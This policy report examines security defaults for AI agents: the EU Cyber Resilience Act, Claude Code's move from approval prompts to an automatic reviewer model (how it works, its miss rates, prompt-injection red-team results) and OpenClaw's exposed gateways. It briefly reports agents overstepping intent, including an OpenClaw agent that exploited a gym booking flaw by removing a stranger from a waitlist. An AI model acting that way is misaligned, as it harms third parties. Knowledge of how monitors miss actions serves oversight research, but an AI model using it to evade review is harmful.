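Microsoft's decision to block macros gives better evidence about attacks, though no law required the change. Macros are small programs inside Office documents. Businesses use them to automate spreadsheets, but criminals also emailed documents with malicious macros and persuaded people to click a button that ran them. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros by default in files from the internet. Sophos' *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images* explains that the change covered Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Access and Visio, and that organisations could still choose a different policy.

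The change made the default harder to override. The old warning had a button that enabled the macros at once. The new one does not, so a user who wants to run the macro must first change the file's properties or move it to a trusted location.

The security company Proofpoint found in *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* that attackers' use of macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Computer Weekly gives the underlying counts for the main type of macro, which attackers used in just under 70 campaigns in the first month and just over 21 in the last.

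Attackers switched to other files. According to The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block*, campaigns using shortcuts or container files, which hold other files, rose by 175% over the same period. Information Security Buzz reports that use of Windows shortcut files alone rose by 1,675%. The large increase probably reflects a low starting point, and without the starting numbers it is impossible to tell whether the total number of attacks fell. Some container files could also get past the macro block because the documents inside them did not always carry the mark that identifies a file from the internet.

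Many attackers also seem to have changed methods before most users had the new setting, since Microsoft announced the main change in February 2022 and started introducing it that spring. The figures come from one company and have no comparison group. Still, the size of the shift suggests that criminals expected the default to stay in place.

Microsoft withdrew the new default in July 2022 after some customers complained, then restored it later that month after security experts criticized the decision. A legal requirement would have prevented the withdrawal, but it could have made a badly designed block harder to fix.

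Attackers who use prompt injection have a similar choice of routes. If agents stopped following links in emails from strangers, attackers could put their instructions in calendar invitations or shared documents. A rule that named only email would soon be out of date. A rule that restricted what an agent could do after reading any outside content would be harder to avoid, but it would also block more legitimate work.

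### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, goes beyond regulating a few device settings and sets security requirements for most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Annex I requires manufacturers to supply products with a "secure by default configuration" and to let users reset them to their original state. The only exception to the secure default is for tailor-made products, where the manufacturer and a business customer may agree on a different configuration. Consumers can change the settings later, but they cannot agree to buy a product that starts out insecure.

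Resetting an agent would restore its original permissions, which would help a user who has clicked "always allow" for months and no longer remembers what the agent can access.

The Act does not define a secure configuration. Manufacturers must assess the risks of their product, including risks from foreseeable use, and apply the requirements on that basis. The Act is more specific about automatic security updates, which must be on by default where appropriate, with an easy way to turn them off. Manufacturers must also limit the ways an attacker could get in, and must process only the data that the product's purpose requires.

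As adopted, the Act applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report serious security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The main duties, including secure defaults, apply from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the general duty into requirements a company can test. A manufacturer that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. The European Commission has asked Europe's standards bodies for a standard on secure default configurations, and for others on particular products such as browsers, operating systems and smart-home assistants. AI agents are not a separate category, so many will depend on the general standards.

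The wording of such standards can determine whether a default has any effect. Under earlier EU security rules for wireless devices, the standards bodies wrote a standard that let users choose not to set a password. In January 2025 the Commission accepted the standard but said that products offering that choice would not be presumed to comply with the rules. A standard for agents could leave a similar gap if it required approval prompts but let users turn them all off on the first screen.

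### Three agents under the Act

The Act almost certainly covers an agent that a company offers for people to install on their laptops, even if the company charges nothing, because the agent is software supplied commercially that connects to a network. The Californian and British laws are narrower in this respect and mainly regulate devices. If the company runs the agent's language model on its own servers, the Act covers that part too, because the agent couldn't work without it. If the agent relies on another company's model, that company's servers are probably outside the Act, but the agent's maker must still take the risk into account.

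It is less clear what a secure default would require of this agent. Prompt injection is a well-known security risk, so an agent that started in bypass mode, running any command without approval or review, would be hard to defend. But the Act doesn't say whether the agent must ask before each command, work in a sandbox or use automatic review. The duty also may not cover some harms. Meta's agent Muse gave a buyer Matt Robb's address, but a regulator might not regard that as a security failure, because no attacker was involved and Robb had granted the permission.

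The Act regulates products, so it generally does not cover an agent that runs only in the provider's cloud and that people use through a website, unless the website supports some other product. Another EU law, NIS2, requires many larger cloud companies to manage security risks but has no equivalent duty about the settings a customer starts with. If the provider also offers a phone app, the app is a product, and the Act covers the provider's cloud systems that the app needs. Two people could then use the same agent with the same access, one through a covered product and the other through an uncovered service. The GDPR's duty to protect personal data by default would apply to the provider in both cases.

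The Act generally does not cover volunteers who publish an agent's code for anyone to use free of charge and make no money from it. They may accept donations as long as they aren't seeking a profit. A foundation or similar organisation that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use has lighter duties, such as having a security policy and cooperating with regulators, and cannot be fined for breaking them. A company that sells its own version of the agent has the full duties of a manufacturer.

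This exemption protects people who share code without pay, but it leaves a gap in the rules for agents such as OpenClaw, which some users have left exposed to the internet. An agent built by volunteers can have the same access to a mailbox as a commercial one. A rule covering volunteers might improve the default settings, but it might also lead them to stop publishing their code. Anyone could still copy the code and change the settings.

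### What makes a default easy to check

The password rule was easy to write because a shared password has almost no benefit for the owner. Lawmakers didn't have to decide how much convenience to give up or predict what each buyer would want to do. Manufacturers saved only a little on production by using shared passwords, so they had no reason to persuade customers to go back to them, as banks did with overdrafts.

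Compliance is also easy to check. An inspector can buy two cameras, set them up and compare the passwords, without reading the manufacturer's risk assessment. Testing whether passwords follow a hidden pattern takes more work, but it still gives a definite answer. Bloomberg Law's *Sizing up California's new password legislation* notes that devices sold to businesses, often inside other products, are harder for inspectors to find.

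A few agent settings could be checked almost as easily as a default password. An inspector could install a new copy of an agent and see whether it starts in bypass mode, whether it can spend money before the user turns payments on, and whether strangers can reach its control panel without a login. The inspector could also grant a permission and check whether it expires on the stated date. A requirement that an agent read only the mail it needs is much harder to test, because what it needs changes with every task. A requirement that automatic review be good enough is also much harder to test.

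Even the simple settings differ from a factory password in two ways. Turning payments on can be useful, so providers have a reason to encourage it, and an inspector would need to check how they ask users to do so. Providers can also change an agent's defaults overnight through an update, or set different defaults for different subscription plans. A regulator would therefore have to repeat its test as the product changed, not just run it once before sale.

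## How Claude Code replaced approval prompts with automatic review

An inspector can easily check whether an agent asks before it acts, but would find it harder to establish whether asking protects anyone. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. During 2026 Anthropic replaced approval prompts with automatic review by a separate model as the default.

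### From prompts to automatic review

When Anthropic introduced automatic review, which it calls "auto mode", Claude Code asked by default before writing any file or running any command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), published on 24 March, calls this "a safe default" but notes that nobody could start a large task and walk away. Some developers avoided the interruptions by using bypass mode, which removes nearly all prompts and checks. Anthropic offered automatic review as a middle option, first as a trial on its Team plan and then, from 10 July, to all users.

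From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on the individual Pro and Max plans and on the Team plan would start with automatic review by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic also stopped charging these customers for the extra computing the reviewer uses. People who had already chosen a different default kept it, but Claude Code could ask them once whether they wanted to switch.

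Enterprise and cloud customers kept the old default for about six weeks so that their administrators could review the change. Since 28 September, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor have started with automatic review "on every plan and provider" unless someone has configured another mode, according to Claude Code's changelog (Anthropic, 2026). A day later, Anthropic extended the default to many unattended runs on other companies' clouds. Administrators can still choose a different starting mode or remove automatic review. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's settings files cannot start a session in bypass mode, but they can override a user's saved choice of approval prompts. If a project's file sets automatic review as the starting mode, Claude Code ignores both that setting and the user's own default and uses the built-in default,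 which is now automatic review.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default in most Claude apps the following week for Pro, Max and Team customers. Enterprise administrators would get an email before it reached their organisations. The change now affects many people who don't write code, but the data Anthropic published to support it came only from Claude Code.

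### How the reviewer works

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out the order of checks. Claude Code first applies any rules the user or employer has written to allow, refuse or ask about particular actions. It then allows read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands (typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer). During automatic review, Claude Code ignores user-written rules broad enough to approve any program in advance, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the reviewer.

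The reviewer is a second language model, by default Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version with the same two stages. In the first stage, the model quickly decides whether to allow the action, leaning towards blocking. If it would block the action, a second stage begins in which the model reasons through the case before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have stopped 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together stopped 0.4%. The second stage also let more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% with the first stage alone to 17% with both.

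The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the actions Claude proposes. It does not receive Claude's explanations, so Claude cannot use them to argue for approval. It also does not receive the contents of web pages, files or command outputs, which might contain a prompt injection. A separate check scans that material and warns Claude if it looks like an attack.

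Hiding so much also makes some actions hard for the reviewer to judge. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and Claude, after searching a shared computer cluster, proposes to cancel job 123. The reviewer cannot tell whether the search showed that job 123 belongs to the user or Claude just picked the closest name. Anthropic's policy is to block such guesses, so some correct ones will be blocked too.

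By default the reviewer blocks actions such as running code straight from the internet, sending sensitive data outside trusted systems, mass deletion in cloud storage, and changes to live services. The user can authorise many of these by asking for them specifically. When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and automatic review resumes once the user approves an action. In unattended runs, with nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't happen and Claude carries on.

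Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that must leave automatic review or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own absolute prohibitions, and a rule that blocks a tool applies even in bypass mode. The reviewer also treats an instruction in the conversation, such as "don't push", as a reason to block, but this protection is weaker because the instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space.

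Neither default does much to limit reading. Under the old default, Claude Code could read files without asking. With automatic review, it asks only the first time Claude's file tools go outside the project folder, and if the user agrees, later reads need no approval. The reviewer may stop Claude from publishing a private file, but Anthropic's servers may already have processed the file's contents by then.

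### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's main argument is that people had stopped reading the prompts. Users approved 97% of them but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that people had stopped reading, since a careful user would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. The comparison with plans doesn't prove it either, because a plan gives people much more to disagree with, such as the order of the work or the choice of design, than a command to run a test does.

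A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. As of June 2026, 62% of users had either used bypass mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Nearly half had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and many of those rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. These users could end the interruptions by giving up the protection, like the bank customers who opted in to overdraft cover partly to stop the marketing.

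To test attention to approval prompts directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and told them only that they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while the automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat.

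The testers refused only six commands that the reviewer allowed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, a gain of just over half a percentage point. People who read the prompts carefully might have added much more to automatic review than these testers, who were clicking through them.

There are good reasons to expect real users to do better than 13.6%. The testers were working in a test environment, where a destructive command threatened nothing of theirs, and they may have assumed the study was designed to be safe. People working on their own company's database have more to lose. On the other hand, the study replaced one prompt with something obviously dangerous, and real mistakes are often harder to spot. The experiment measured only missed dangers, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

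Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only data from customers who had agreed to this. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database.

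This comparison has three weaknesses. Users chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves. No person checked the grades. The percentages also depend on how many sessions of each kind the safety systems flagged. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 flagged manual sessions and 72 flagged automatic ones, so automatic review would look slightly worse. Ruling this out would require the real numbers.

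Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the reviewer, mostly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo kept a second set of attacks secret. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The improvement is therefore probably not limited to attacks Anthropic had seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because the attacks were artificial and malicious, the 7% doesn't measure how often the reviewer misses ordinary mistakes.

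Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each at Anthropic's request. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models under automatic review. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against the latest Claude models in bypass mode, so the models themselves provided nearly all of the protection. The reviewer mattered more in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where attacks on the GPT-5.6 Sol model succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with automatic review. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer soon afterwards, so the 5.8% figure may be out of date.

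Anthropic gains from the change if agents that work for longer lead customers to use and pay for more. It reports that business customers who adopted automatic review produce about 25% more code submissions, although keen users may have adopted it first. It has also published unfavorable results, including a 17% miss rate on 52 real cases, which it calls "the honest number". With so few cases, the true rate for that version could plausibly have been from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

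### Tests by other researchers

Anthropic found that its reviewer usually recognised a dangerous action but sometimes misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested that weakness in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They gave each agent 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files, and the requests often didn't specify whose jobs or files the agent could touch. The reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked 10% to 37% of in-scope actions.

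These miss rates make the reviewers look somewhat worse than they are. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say to delete only the user's own. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved. When the researchers added the missing restriction to the request, the reviewer blocked the same action.

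Across those 132 actions, stating the limits reduced the miss rate from 67–92% to 8–26% and also reduced wrongful blocks. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not reliably help. In practice, though, users often don't think of a limit until an agent has crossed it.

The result for Claude Code is based on only 24 out-of-scope actions, and the reviewer wasn't consistent. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 actions three times, the reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. A regulator that tested a reviewer only once could easily get a misleading result.

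People can also do much better than Anthropic's testers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. When automatic review screened the actions first, people stopped 53.9% but saw ten prompts instead of 18.

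In this experiment, the reviewer referred all seven excessive actions to the user, so people made the final decision on them in both groups. The study shows that a reviewer can remove nearly half the prompts with little apparent loss of protection, but it doesn't show whether a reviewer could replace people.

A third group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They did worst, stopping only about 40% of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Yan assigned some of this group later and not at random, so how much worse they did is uncertain.

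Several differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, while Claude Code's testers saw commands. Sessions lasted about 11 minutes, probably too short for much fatigue. The participants also had little to do except judge the agent, whereas a programmer answers prompts during other work. Neither study put anything real at stake.

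### What the figures imply together

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how much each default protects users overall. Suppose 1,000 dangerous commands arise, a quarter of them in sessions that start in bypass mode, where nothing stops them. If users refuse 13.6% of the other 750 when prompted, they stop 102 commands, or about 10% of the total. If the automatic reviewer blocks 89% of the 750, it stops about 668, or 67% of the total.

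This relies on three uncertain assumptions: that dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, that a quarter of sessions use bypass mode under either default, and that the rates from the tester study hold in real work.

| Change to the assumptions | Stopped by prompts | Stopped by automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 67% |
| Dangerous commands are twice as common in bypass sessions | 8% | 53% |
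| Automatic review reduces bypass mode to 10% of sessions | 10% | 80% |
| Users refuse 60%, as in Yan's study | 45% | 67% |
| Users refuse 60%, and the reviewer blocks 46%, as for vague requests in Yang and colleagues' test | 45% | 34% |

Automatic review does better in every row except the last, which compares attentive users with a reviewer that lacks information about the task's limits. That case is realistic for some people, such as an engineer who reads every prompt and knows which files belong to colleagues, but it is probably unusual among people who answer dozens of prompts a day.

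The estimate for prompts may also be too generous, because it assumes that every dangerous command outside bypass mode triggers a prompt. Many users had given Claude Code permission to run commands without asking. Automatic review is less affected because it ignores the broadest of those permissions.

Bypass mode limits what either default can achieve. If a quarter of dangerous commands ran in bypass mode, even a perfect check would stop only 75% of them. If automatic review interrupts people less, some may give up bypass mode, which could matter as much as further improvements to the reviewer. Anthropic has not published what share of sessions have started in bypass mode since the default changed.

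### How other agents handle permission

Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents and compared them with 21 designs from researchers. They found that companies tended to offer either constant prompts or an automatic reviewer that users could barely see or control. None of the 21 designs combined little effort for the user, precisely defined rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgment. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

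Users could do little about the hidden approvals and lasting permissions that the two researchers found in Anthropic's agents. They could stop Claude's chatbot from approving actions itself only by removing its access to the tool. They could permanently withdraw Claude Cowork's access to a folder only through the operating system, where that was possible, or by uninstalling the app. Codex had an explicit switch for automatic review, but the switch applied to every tool in a session or to none. If a law required approval prompts, an inspector would have to watch what the agent did, because a setting called "Needs approval" could satisfy the law's wording while a model gave some of the approvals.

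Another approach is to predict what each user would choose. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data a future assistant could share in situations such as booking travel or managing money. A model that learned from each person's earlier answers and those of similar people predicted that person's choices correctly 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when it was most confident. Without the person's earlier answers, it was correct 66.9% of the time.

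However, accurately predicting what users would share doesn't necessarily lead to good decisions. Almost all participants (97%) shared more than a task required at least once. When people wrongly believed that a task needed some piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. An assistant that copied them would repeat these mistakes without the pause that a prompt provides. It would also get about one choice in seven wrong by the user's own standard. The participants answered questions about imaginary situations, so they might choose differently with real bank details.

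In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a system for comparing such designs and tested six in three scenarios. They found that input from users could greatly improve privacy and security, and that help from a model could reduce the effort of deciding. No design was best in every scenario. They simulated the users, including their fatigue, so the results can show how fatigue would affect each design but not how quickly real people tire.

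### The effect of an "ask every time" law

If a law in early 2026 had required every agent to ask before each action unless the user chose otherwise, Claude Code's default, which Anthropic called safe, would already have come close to complying. The law would have stopped Anthropic from making automatic review the starting mode in August, but users could still have used bypass mode or approved whole classes of commands in advance, as many already did to avoid prompts.

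Many people would probably have switched to automatic review anyway. Claude Code's prompts for shell commands now include an option to approve the command and switch to automatic review, so a tired user can leave the default with one choice. Lauren Willis calls defaults like this slippery, although here leaving the default may make the user safer. The law would mainly have affected people who kept the prompts and had stopped reading them. If the tester study is even roughly right, they would have been less protected from obvious dangers than they are now.

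A stricter version could have banned both bypass mode and automatic review. By the calculation above, that would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 10% to 13.6%, but it would have interrupted everyone. The gain might not have lasted, because people become less attentive as they see more prompts. Testers who had seen 50 prompts caught only about 5% of dangerous commands.

The law would have helped users more when they receive few prompts and can understand them. An assistant that asks before buying a lounge pass lets its owner make a real decision, and in Yan's study, most of the people who had to approve every action refused that purchase. The law would also have protected careful programmers from a change they might not have noticed, since many of them received only one notice that Claude Code had stopped asking for approval.

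A law could instead have accepted either a person's approval or a reviewer that had passed an independent test. Anthropic could then have changed its default only after showing its evidence to someone else. The regulator would have had to decide what to test, which matters because Claude Code's reviewer usually caught certain kinds of action when the user stated the limits but missed most of them when the request was vague.

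## OpenClaw and the limits of defaults in open-source agents

Anthropic sets Claude Code's default permissions, so a regulator would know whom to hold responsible for them. Responsibility is less clear for OpenClaw, an open-source agent whose code anyone may copy, change and run.

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 as a hobby project. It quickly became popular in the last week of January 2026. He renamed it twice during that time, from Clawdbot to Moltbot after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and then to OpenClaw. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the number of copies visible on the internet rose from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in under a week. By May, according to Pirch and colleagues, only five projects on GitHub had more stars, which users give to projects they like.

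OpenClaw runs on the owner's computer or a rented server and takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. It can run commands, read and change files, browse the web and send messages. It also holds the access keys for whatever accounts the owner connects. Owners can add "skills", which are instructions and programs written by other people. A component called the gateway receives messages and provides a browser control page. Anyone who gets into that page can use the agent as if they owned it.

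### Local connections and unapproved commands

People who complain about OpenClaw's defaults often mix up two settings. One determines which computers can connect to the gateway, and the other determines whether the agent needs approval to run a command.

Censys wrote at the end of January 2026 that OpenClaw accepted only connections from the same computer by default. A GitLab security advisory describes the same default in versions up to 2026.2.9, released in February, and the project's documentation from May and November also gives this default. For ordinary installations, this evidence contradicts the blogger davidtkeane, who blamed "insecure default bindings" for leaving gateways open to the entire internet.

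Containers are the exception because they run a program in a closed environment with its own network connection, so the owner's browser, which is outside the container, can't reach a gateway that accepts only local connections. OpenClaw's *Document Docker bridge networking and loopback bind caveat* explains this problem to users of Docker, the best-known container software, and suggests ways around it, such as accepting connections from other machines. The blogger's copy, which ran in Docker in February, was already set that way. A script for Podman, a similar tool, also accepted outside connections by default until OpenClaw's developers changed the default to local-only. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, the current container images still accept outside connections by default, and owners should require a login.

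The default for commands is much looser. As of May 2026, OpenClaw ran commands on the owner's computer without approval prompts or a sandbox unless the owner changed the settings. OpenClaw's developers call this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself" (UX means user experience). The default was very close to Claude Code's bypass mode, which users have to choose. Sandboxing was still off by default in version 2.0, released on 30 August, according to TechSpot.

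The developers reason that each copy serves one trusted owner, who could run the same commands by hand. But they acknowledge that prompt injection can reach the agent through web pages and email even if only the owner can message it. They advise owners to start with "the smallest access that still works", and they publish a stricter configuration that blocks commands. Owners have to find and install that configuration themselves, so least privilege is only advice in OpenClaw.

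An incident Willison (2026) recorded in August shows why the two defaults need separate treatment. An OpenClaw agent was trying to get its owner into a class at an Australian gym. It found that the booking site didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, tested this by removing the person at the top of the waiting list, and told its owner that they had moved from fourth place to third. No outsider had broken into the agent, so a local-only gateway would not have prevented this. An approval prompt might have prevented it, if the owner had read the prompt and cared about the person losing their place.

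### How owners undid the network default

João Cruz of the security company Bitsight installed OpenClaw to find out why so many gateways were on the internet. In *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz explains that many people wanted an assistant they could reach from anywhere, so they rented a cheap server and opened the gateway to outside connections during setup. Online influencers recommended running it this way.

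The software did have safeguards, but owners could get around them. The control page at first would not work over an unencrypted connection from another machine, but the error message named the setting that would relax the check. The page then required a password or token (a long code that serves as a password), but it accepted a single letter. Some owners instead ran the gateway behind another program that made outside visitors look local, which could leave the agent with no login at all.

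These users left the default because it blocked the feature they wanted. Unlike the bank customers who opted in to overdraft cover, they faced no sales pitch. The error message also suggested a safer route through a private network, but Cruz thought most users would find that too much work. Users would probably have kept the restrictive default longer if connecting safely from a phone had been as easy as connecting unsafely.

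Internet scans cannot measure what share of owners kept the default, because they cannot detect a local-only gateway. If OpenClaw had a million users, 50,000 exposed copies would mean that 95% had kept the gateway private.

### Why the counts differ

Published counts of exposed OpenClaw copies range from about 21,000 to nearly 500,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported that SecurityScorecard, a security-ratings company, had found 40,214. Constantinescu (2026) reported in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* that the figure had passed 135,000 by 12 February. AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* reported that a public "watchboard" later listed more than 250,000. In an interview carried by Claw Times, Etay Maor of Cato Networks searched Censys's data live and found almost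 half a million, up from 230,000 a week earlier. But CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, found only 63,070 in Censys's data.

| Who counted | When (2026) | Method | Copies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | Search for the control page's title | 21,639 |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Daily scans of OpenClaw's usual port, added together | Over 30,000 |
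| SecurityScorecard | Early February | Its own internet scans | 40,214 |
| SecurityScorecard | 12 February | Its own internet scans | Over 135,000 |
| Watchboard | Not given | Public list of reachable copies | 250,586 |
| Maor | Late March | Live search of Censys's data | Nearly 500,000 |
| CyberDesserts | 31 March | Censys data, limited to copies that had just responded | 63,070 |

Some of the increase is real, because more people were installing OpenClaw. The rest comes from differences in counting. Cruz added up every copy seen over 13 days, while Censys counted those visible at one time. Suppose 10,000 copies are online each day, and each day 1,000 of them disappear and 1,000 new ones replace them. A single scan would find 10,000 copies, while 13 daily scans would find 22,000 different ones. SecurityScorecard's 40,214 copies shared only 28,663 internet addresses, so counting addresses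 instead of copies would give a lower total. Censys's January search also looked for the titles "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control", so it could have missed copies that already had the new name.

The largest gap is between Maor's figure and CyberDesserts', though both came from Censys data at about the same time. The number of installations is unlikely to have changed eightfold in a few days, so the searches must have differed. The lower figure is more trustworthy as a count of live copies, because CyberDesserts published its query and included only gateways that Censys had recently scanned.

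### Missing logins and actual harm

Censys found that most of the exposed gateways it saw still required a token to log in, but it gave no exact share.

Other figures describe known security flaws, which a login may not prevent. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* flagged 35.4% of observed copies as vulnerable to an attacker running commands on them, while Infosecurity Magazine reported that 63% of the copies SecurityScorecard observed were vulnerable. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies agents, cites more than 15,000 directly exploitable copies out of about 500,000, or roughly 3%. These estimates differ too much for any of them to be a good measure of how many owners were in danger.

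There is less evidence of actual harm. MITRE (2026), an American research organisation, describes how a security researcher found hundreds of exposed control pages on 25 January, reached the credentials for connected apps and took full control of a container. This proved that a takeover was possible, but it was a researcher's test. SecurityScorecard also linked 549 exposed copies, about 1.4% of those it had found, to earlier breach activity, but a breach at the same address may have had nothing to do with OpenClaw. Attackers were looking for exposed gateways, though, and Cruz quotes the operators of a decoy gateway who saw the first probes within minutes.

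Some attacks didn't depend on exposure. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker take over even a local-only copy if its owner clicked a malicious link. The developers fixed it shortly before it became public, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. Fadilpašić's *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (2026) reported several malicious skills published by criminals, including two that steal information from Macs. Installing one of these gives the attacker access, whatever the network setting.

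### What the developers changed

OpenClaw's developers tightened several defaults without any legal requirement. In early January, OpenClaw's *clawdbot 2026.1.8* (2026) introduced pairing for direct messages. A stranger who writes to the agent now gets a short code, and the agent ignores their messages until the owner approves the code. The first version under the OpenClaw name, released at the end of January, removed the option to run the gateway with no login. Setup now creates a token automatically, even for a local-only gateway. In March, OpenClaw (2026) also began blocking skills and plug-ins by default if its scanner found dangerous code in what they install.

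An audit command, expanded by the developers in January, checks for problems such as missing logins and groups that anyone can join. It can repair some of them, but the repairs are deliberately narrow and don't turn on approval prompts for commands. The owner also has to know about the audit and run it. The agent's own settings tool may provide more useful protection because it blocks changes to the rules on command approval, so a prompt injection can't use it to loosen them.

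In September the security company Trail of Bits completed an outside audit of OpenClaw. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the audit confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two high-severity and none critical, and that the developers fixed everything that needed action. One lesson was that an agent partway through a long task should lose access as soon as the owner withdraws it. A rule that lets users revoke permissions would achieve little if running tasks kept their old access.

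Better defaults don't automatically reach existing users. OpenClaw (2026) added an automatic updater in February but left it off by default. Cruz saw the number of Moltbot copies grow even after the project was renamed OpenClaw, and those older versions could still run without a login.

CyberDesserts concluded that exposure had fallen by about 53% between February and the end of March. It compared SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 with Censys's count of 63,070, so the difference may reflect different scanning methods. Censys's own figures nearly tripled between 31 January and 31 March, although its search terms had also changed. These counts are therefore not good evidence of a fall. Even a real fall could have come from people losing interest in OpenClaw, and it wouldn't show whether the remaining copies were safer.

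### Whom a mandated default could reach

A law could require the official version of OpenClaw to start with approval prompts or a sandbox. A regulator could apply this requirement to the person or organisation that decides what goes into each official release. Enforcing it against individual volunteers would be impractical. Webteractive's *OpenClaw 2.0* counts 933 contributors to the August release, 569 of them first-time contributors. Changing the defaults would take little work, because the stricter settings already exist.

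A required restrictive default would protect people who install the official version of OpenClaw and leave its settings alone, but not those who turn the prompts off or install a copy with the old settings. Regulators probably couldn't police what people do with free software on their own computers, and a law that tried to would be closer to a ban than a default.

The best argument for exempting volunteers, as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act largely does, is that legal risk could stop them from publishing their code. The code earns them no money to pay for lawyers or fines, and publishing it lets outsiders find faults and build safer versions. OpenClaw's developers also fixed several serious problems within weeks, probably faster than a regulator would have acted. Steinberger had warned that "Most non-techies should not install this", and the setup screen carried prominent warnings.

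However, warnings didn't stop non-experts from using the software. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a growing group of users who lack the skills to secure it. The developers restricted strangers' access but still let the agent run commands without approval, which they regard as part of the product's appeal. Voluntary improvement may therefore stop where safety makes the agent less convenient. A duty covering only one or two settings in the official release would address this and burden volunteers much less than a full compliance regime, though even a small duty needs a penalty to have much effect.

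The case for exempting companies that host or repackage OpenClaw is much weaker, because they have staff and a legal address, and there are far fewer of them. About half of the copies that CyberDesserts counted ran on servers belonging to Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. A rule that bound these three companies could have reached roughly 31,000 exposed copies, although a rule made outside China might not bind them.

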